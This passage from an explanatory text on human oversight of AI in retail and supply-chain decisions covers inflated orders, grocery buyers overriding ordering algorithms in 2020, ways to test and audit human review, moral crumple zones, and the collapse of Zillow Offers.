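Inflated orders can distort allocation even more when the model maximises profit. If only the retailer inflates its order, to 1,400 units, the model will send it all 1,000 units, for an apparent profit of $25,000. If the retailer can sell only 700 and returns the rest for a refund, the manufacturer earns $17,500, which is $5,400 less than it would have earned with honest orders. The hospitals and distributors get nothing until the returned units arrive.

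The manager's screen would also show the wrong trade-off. The model would calculate the cost of every hospital unit as $15, as if the retailer could sell any unit it received, when the first 300 would actually cost at most $8 each. Inflated orders also distort floors. An 80% floor on a hospital order inflated to 800 would reserve 640 oximeters for a group that needs 400.

So the firm should base shares and floors on what customers use, and check orders before relying on them. For example, it could count an order only up to 120% of the customer's average over the past year. If the retailer usually buys 600 a month, its order for 1,400 would count as 720. Barring customers from canceling orders or returning goods would also discourage exaggerated orders, though small distributors may be unable to take that risk.

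Past purchases are an imperfect guide to need. Limits based on them shut out new customers, reward anyone who stocked up before the shortage, and do the most harm to a hospital whose patient numbers have really doubled. A person should be able to raise the limit for a customer that provides evidence, such as admission figures, and the AI can show that evidence beside the order. This makes good use of private information, since a sales manager who visits the hospital may know that its new ward has opened.

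### Grocery buyers in 2020

Buyers may also order too much simply because they are worried. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied a distribution centre at a European online grocer. Its software recommended orders with this formula:

order = forecast sales until delivery + safety stock − stock on hand or on its way

Buyers found safety stock, the extra amount that protects against forecast errors, the easiest of these figures to change. Before the pandemic, their orders stayed fairly close to those the algorithm would have recommended. In 2020, they ordered considerably more.

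The researchers simulated what would have happened to 28 products that year if the buyers had followed the algorithm. Availability, the share of days on which a product didn't run out, would have been 10.6% higher, or 16.2% higher with an algorithm that adapted faster. These are relative increases. The paper's figures imply that availability would have risen from about 84% to 93% with the first algorithm and to 98% with the faster one.

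On average, the buyers held about 2.3 more days' worth of stock than the algorithm would have, yet products ran out more often. This suggests that much of the extra stock was in the wrong products or arrived at the wrong time, although the paper's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the difference in stock was more than chance.

The slower algorithm set the safety stock from the spread of forecast errors over the previous 30 days. The simplest of the faster ones updates its estimate of that spread every day:

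new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × latest error²

Suppose a product's forecast errors have had a standard deviation of 10 units, and then a lockdown begins and the forecast is wrong by 50 units. If β is 0.5, the new variance is half of 10² plus half of 50², or 1,300, which is a standard deviation of 36. The 30-day method raises the standard deviation only to about 13, because the lockdown error is just one of the 30 it averages. For a 95% chance of not running out, the grocer needs about 1.64 standard deviations of safety stock, which is 59 units with the β method and 22 with the 30-day method. The buyers were right that the algorithm reacted too slowly, even though their own adjustments made things worse.

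The simulation probably makes the algorithms look better than they were. It treats recorded sales as demand, but when a product ran out in 2020, the records don't show how much more customers would have bought. The simulated orders therefore had less demand to meet than real ones would have. Wang and colleagues also had to infer which algorithm the grocer was using from an interview and from how well it matched past orders. They assumed that suppliers would have delivered the same proportion of any order, whatever its size. If suppliers did ration this way, the buyers had a good reason to order more than they needed, and the researchers cannot distinguish that motive from distrust of the algorithm.

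The researchers suggest that during a disruption, people lack the time to understand an algorithm and developers lack the time to improve it. That explanation fits their interviews and earlier research, but they have not tested it. It gives grocers another reason to prepare early. In a quiet month, a grocer can add a faster formula and show buyers how it behaved in the last crisis.

It can also give buyers a better way to act on their worries. A buyer who thinks that running out of baby formula would be much worse than running out of crisps should be able to raise the formula's target availability from 95% to 99% and have the software calculate the stock needed. In the lockdown example, this would increase the safety stock from 59 units to 84.

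## Testing the design and recognising failure

A grocer that adds a faster safety-stock formula in a quiet month needs to test the software and its buyers together before the next crisis. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that a system combining people and software can have the weaknesses of both, for example when people slow the software down and their biases make its results inconsistent. Testing the software and the buyers separately would miss these problems.

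### Four tests, in order

The cheapest test is to replay a past disruption, such as a port closure. The firm runs the new design on its records and checks when each trigger fires, how many cases reach reviewers and which limits restrict the software's decisions. A replay can't show how customers would have responded to prices the firm never charged, or what reviewers would have decided. The replay also has to give the software only the information the firm had on each day. Results will look better than they would have been at the time if a forecast uses sales figures corrected a month later, or if a language model's training data included news reports of how long the closure lasted.

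Next, the firm can run the AI in parallel, with the AI making live proposals while staff decide as before. This shows whether the data arrive on time and how many cases the AI would escalate in an ordinary week. A parallel run tests orders better than prices. If the AI proposes 500 cartons of milk and the shop sells 480 without running out, the AI's order would have left 20 unsold. But the AI's prices remain untested, because customers never see them.

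The firm can then give the AI real authority over a few randomly chosen shops or products and compare them with the rest. This is the first test of how customers and reviewers respond in practice, but a small launch can miss rare events. If a supplier fails once every two years on average, a three-month trial has only a 12% chance of including a failure. Reviewers who carefully read five escalations a day may also start skimming when a full launch brings 50. The firm should therefore also simulate a disruption by feeding an invented port closure into a copy of the system and having the usual reviewers respond within a time limit.

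After the full launch, the firm can keep measuring what its people add by blocking a random share of overrides, as Zalando did, and letting a random share of escalated proposals go ahead without review. The difference in results between these cases and the rest is the value of the override or the review.

Blocking some overrides at random to measure what they add takes a lot of data. Suppose profit per product has a standard deviation of €200 and an override adds €10 on average. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs about 6,300 blocked overrides and 6,300 allowed ones. If it blocks only one in ten, it needs about 35,000 overrides in total, 3,500 of them blocked. The firm should also exclude decisions about contested values and cases where a mistake could injure someone or break the law, so this test can't measure the value of those reviews.

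### What to measure

Suppose a retailer's AI places 10,400 orders a month and escalates 400 of them. Its monthly report might look like this:

| Measure | This month | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations that changed the outcome | 60 of 400, or 15% | Some changes make the order worse |
| Errors among cases never escalated | About 2%, from a sample | The person checking may miss errors |
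| Profit or service gained per override | $40, from overrides held back at random | A short test misses later effects, such as leftover stock |
| Time to answer | 90% before the deadline | A quick answer may come from someone who didn't read the case |
| How often limits bind | 1.1% of proposals, against an expected 1% | A normal total can hide one product group with a problem |

For allocation decisions, the firm should measure service, such as the share of days on which hospitals had stock, instead of profit. For response times, it should count missed deadlines, because a monthly average would hide a few hours like those in which requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed the staff answering them.

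The retailer should check the threshold using the cases that only just qualified for review, because the 15% in the first row can't show whether the threshold is right. At the earlier costs of $15 and $600, a review is worth its cost if it has at least a 2.5% chance of correcting an error. If reviewers correct 10% of these borderline cases, the retailer should escalate more cases, and if they correct 1%, it should escalate fewer.

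### Errors that nobody escalated

To estimate how many errors its triggers miss, the retailer has someone check a random 300 of the 10,000 orders that went through without review. The checker finds errors in six, or 2% of the sample, which suggests about 200 errors in the 10,000 orders.

With only six errors, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If the true error rate were 0.74%, only 2.5% of such samples would contain six or more errors, and if it were 4.3%, only 2.5% would contain six or fewer. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 70 to 430 errors. Checking 1,200 orders and finding 24 errors would narrow it to about 130 to 300, so four times as many checks would roughly halve the uncertainty.

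Based on the audit, if all 60 of the reviewers' changes corrected real errors, the triggers caught 60 of about 260 errors, or 23%. Allowing for uncertainty, the share is between 12% and 45%.

Missing 200 errors a month doesn't necessarily mean the design has failed. At $600 each, the errors cost $120,000, which is less than the $150,000 it would cost to review all 10,000 orders. But if five of the six errors in the sample were among its 30 new products, the error rate for new products would be about 17%, and the retailer should review more of them, probably all.

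The auditor can also be wrong. An auditor who misses a third of all errors would find six out of nine, and one who wrongly marks 1% of sound orders as errors would add about three false ones. A second person should recheck every reported error and some of the orders that passed, without seeing the AI's confidence.

Both should judge each order by what the firm could have known when it placed the order. Ordering 1,000 air filters on a 70% chance of high demand was a sound decision even if customers then wanted only 400.

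### The sign each failure leaves

Reviewers who approve orders without checking them respond quickly and change little, but so do competent reviewers working with a good AI. To tell the two apart, the retailer can add 20 orders with known mistakes, such as an extra zero, to the month's escalations, and set a hard limit that stops these orders from going out. If reviewers approve 12 of the 20, they aren't checking properly.

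**Habitual override** shows up as an override rate that hardly varies between kinds of case. That pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, since the car-parts merchants showed it and still raised profit. The retailer needs to know the profit per override. If it is zero or negative, the habit is costing money.

**Triggers that fail to fire** are harder to notice. When the model is confidently wrong, it escalates no more cases than usual, reviewers answer on time and proposals stay within their limits. Only the audit findings and the final results get worse. In the port closure example, the error rate rose from 1.2% to about 6%. A monthly sample of 300 orders would contain about 18 errors instead of four, but the retailer might not see them for weeks. If it checked 15 orders each working day, it should find four or five errors in the first week, compared with the usual one.

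**Thresholds that no longer match the market** tend to trigger too many reviews. If prices rise by 20%, an order that used to cost $9,000 costs $10,800 and crosses a $10,000 trigger, although it contains the same goods. The retailer escalates more cases, and a smaller share of the reviews change anything. Recommended prices will also hit last year's ceiling more often. The retailer should recalculate its thresholds from current costs, because telling reviewers to work faster would only hide the problem.

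**Loss of the skill to intervene** may go unnoticed until someone needs it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reviews research showing that pilots' skills decline when automation takes over, and that pilots generally become less aware of what the aircraft is doing. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, two of its three pilots had significant flying time only in highly automated Airbuses.

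A planner who has approved the AI's orders for three years may be no better prepared to divide scarce stock by hand than she was at launch. Her override rate will probably fall, but it would also fall if the AI had improved. The firm can test her skill directly by having her decide a small random share of cases without seeing the AI's proposal, and by comparing her speed and accuracy in drills with her results at launch. These tests also give her practice.

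### Responsibility without control

The remaining failure is to hold a person responsible without giving her the time or power to act. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made serious mistakes, including shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them.

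In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver may have been looking at her phone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that she faced a charge of negligent homicide.

Elish doesn't claim that every accident ends this way. After the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced it to the manufacturer.

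Experiments give mixed support to her account. In *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 780 participants read about a patient who died after a hospital AI misjudged how urgent the case was. They blamed the nurse overseeing the AI about equally whether she approved each of its decisions or stepped in only when necessary. When the system lacked the conditions for proper human control, participants blamed the nurse no less. They did blame the hospital's IT staff and board more, so the people in charge did not escape blame as Elish might fear.

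Other studies found that people were willing to blame a machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed machine drivers as much as human drivers in similar roles. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm, and that the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Participants in these studies judged invented cases, while Elish studied newspaper headlines and official statements after real accidents, where a company may have reasons to blame the operator.

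A reply on AIhub argues that Elish's account starts too late, because operators also do the constant corrective work that prevents most failures, and others then credit the AI with the reliability. A planner who phones suppliers to fix 30 orders a month, without recording an override, makes the AI look better than it is. If the firm then cuts her job, the errors she was fixing will appear. The firm should therefore make such corrections easy to record.

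Researchers also disagree about when a person in this position is responsible for the outcome. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for strict answerability, which means the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she carried out the formal checks, because otherwise inspection records can create an illusion of control. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures how much the operator contributes to the outcome. If the best she can do is always follow the automation, her causal responsibility is zero, and it may be unfair to blame her for the result. In a retailer, strict answerability makes more sense for the director who set the thresholds and staffing than for the planner who has to work with them.

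A reviewer's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to how much control she has. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each participant with six, four, two or one of six possible actions, always including the right one if there was one. Participants with one action made better decisions but felt less responsible for a crash. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. A designer could therefore make reviewers feel responsible just by adding a decoy option, which Faas and colleagues warn against.

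A better check uses four conditions that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from Sterz and colleagues: the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The firm can ask whether a planner can change an order before it ships, knows what the forecast includes and has time to think, and whether her bonus rewards a different result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that some systems let a person stop the process but not otherwise change it. If a planner can reject an order for 1,000 filters but can't reduce it to 400, rejecting it leaves the shop with none.

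The firm can use its measures to detect this problem before an accident happens. A manager who has six hours a day to sign 480 approvals has 45 seconds for each. Frequent fallback actions suggest that answers come too late to affect the decisions. In either case, the firm should give her fewer cases or stop naming her as the person responsible for them.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018, Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes for cash to renovate and resell. In November 2021, it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said that it had needed to forecast home prices three to six months ahead and had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. It had tested this plan on historical data and in simulations.

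The actual results swung much further, from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

Zillow's chief financial officer said that the forecasts had not kept up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of the year, and that price growth then slowed sharply. The chief executive said the company had been unable to predict prices accurately enough to make this "a safe business to be in".

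What staff could override is less certain, because the public account comes from a shareholders' lawsuit. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) repeats the allegations without deciding whether they are true. The shareholders allege that a pricing expert adjusted the estimate from Zillow's valuation model, the Zestimate, and that other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change. In February 2021, Zillow launched a programme in some markets that made initial offers without a pricing expert.

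The shareholders also allege that Zillow was missing its purchase targets and responded with "Project Ketchup". Between about June and August, it offered an average of 4% to 8% more in all markets than its algorithm and analysts had suggested. The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024) adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid contractors, who began to refuse work, so unrenovated homes piled up. The case was still in dispute when Zillow (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the order that let shareholders sue as a group.

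Later accounts differ on what caused the failure. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) quotes an economist who said that "COVID broke our models", which blames the forecast. The lawsuit blames people who overrode the forecast to buy more homes. Both could be right. The result per home fell by almost 12 percentage points from the second quarter to the midpoint of the fourth-quarter estimate. If each extra percentage point on an offer cost Zillow a point of profit, the alleged increases would explain roughly a third to two-thirds of that fall. This calculation is rough and uses unproven figures, but it leaves a large part of the fall that forecast errors could explain.

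In the second quarter, Zillow's gain of 5.76% was nearly three times the 2% limit, so the forecasts were already badly wrong, even though the error made money. A trigger that applied to gains as well as losses would have sent the forecast for investigation. Instead, Zillow's chief operating officer told investors in September that some of the improvements were "durable", according to the court's 2022 order.

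If managers did raise all offers, Zillow could also have left a random share unchanged and compared the profit on homes bought with and without the increase. It should have measured forecast errors separately for the homes it bought. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers, and they were probably more likely to accept when the offer was too high, so forecasts that were right on average could still be too high for those homes.

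Both comparisons would have taken months, because Zillow learned how good a purchase was only when it resold the home. Meanwhile, it was buying more than three homes for each one it sold. A limit on total exposure could have protected it during the wait. For example, Zillow could have capped its unsold homes at twice its latest quarterly sales, or about 6,000 that autumn. Fortune (2021) reports that it had 9,800. The right number is easier to choose in hindsight, but such a cap works before anyone knows whether the forecast or the people overriding it are at fault.
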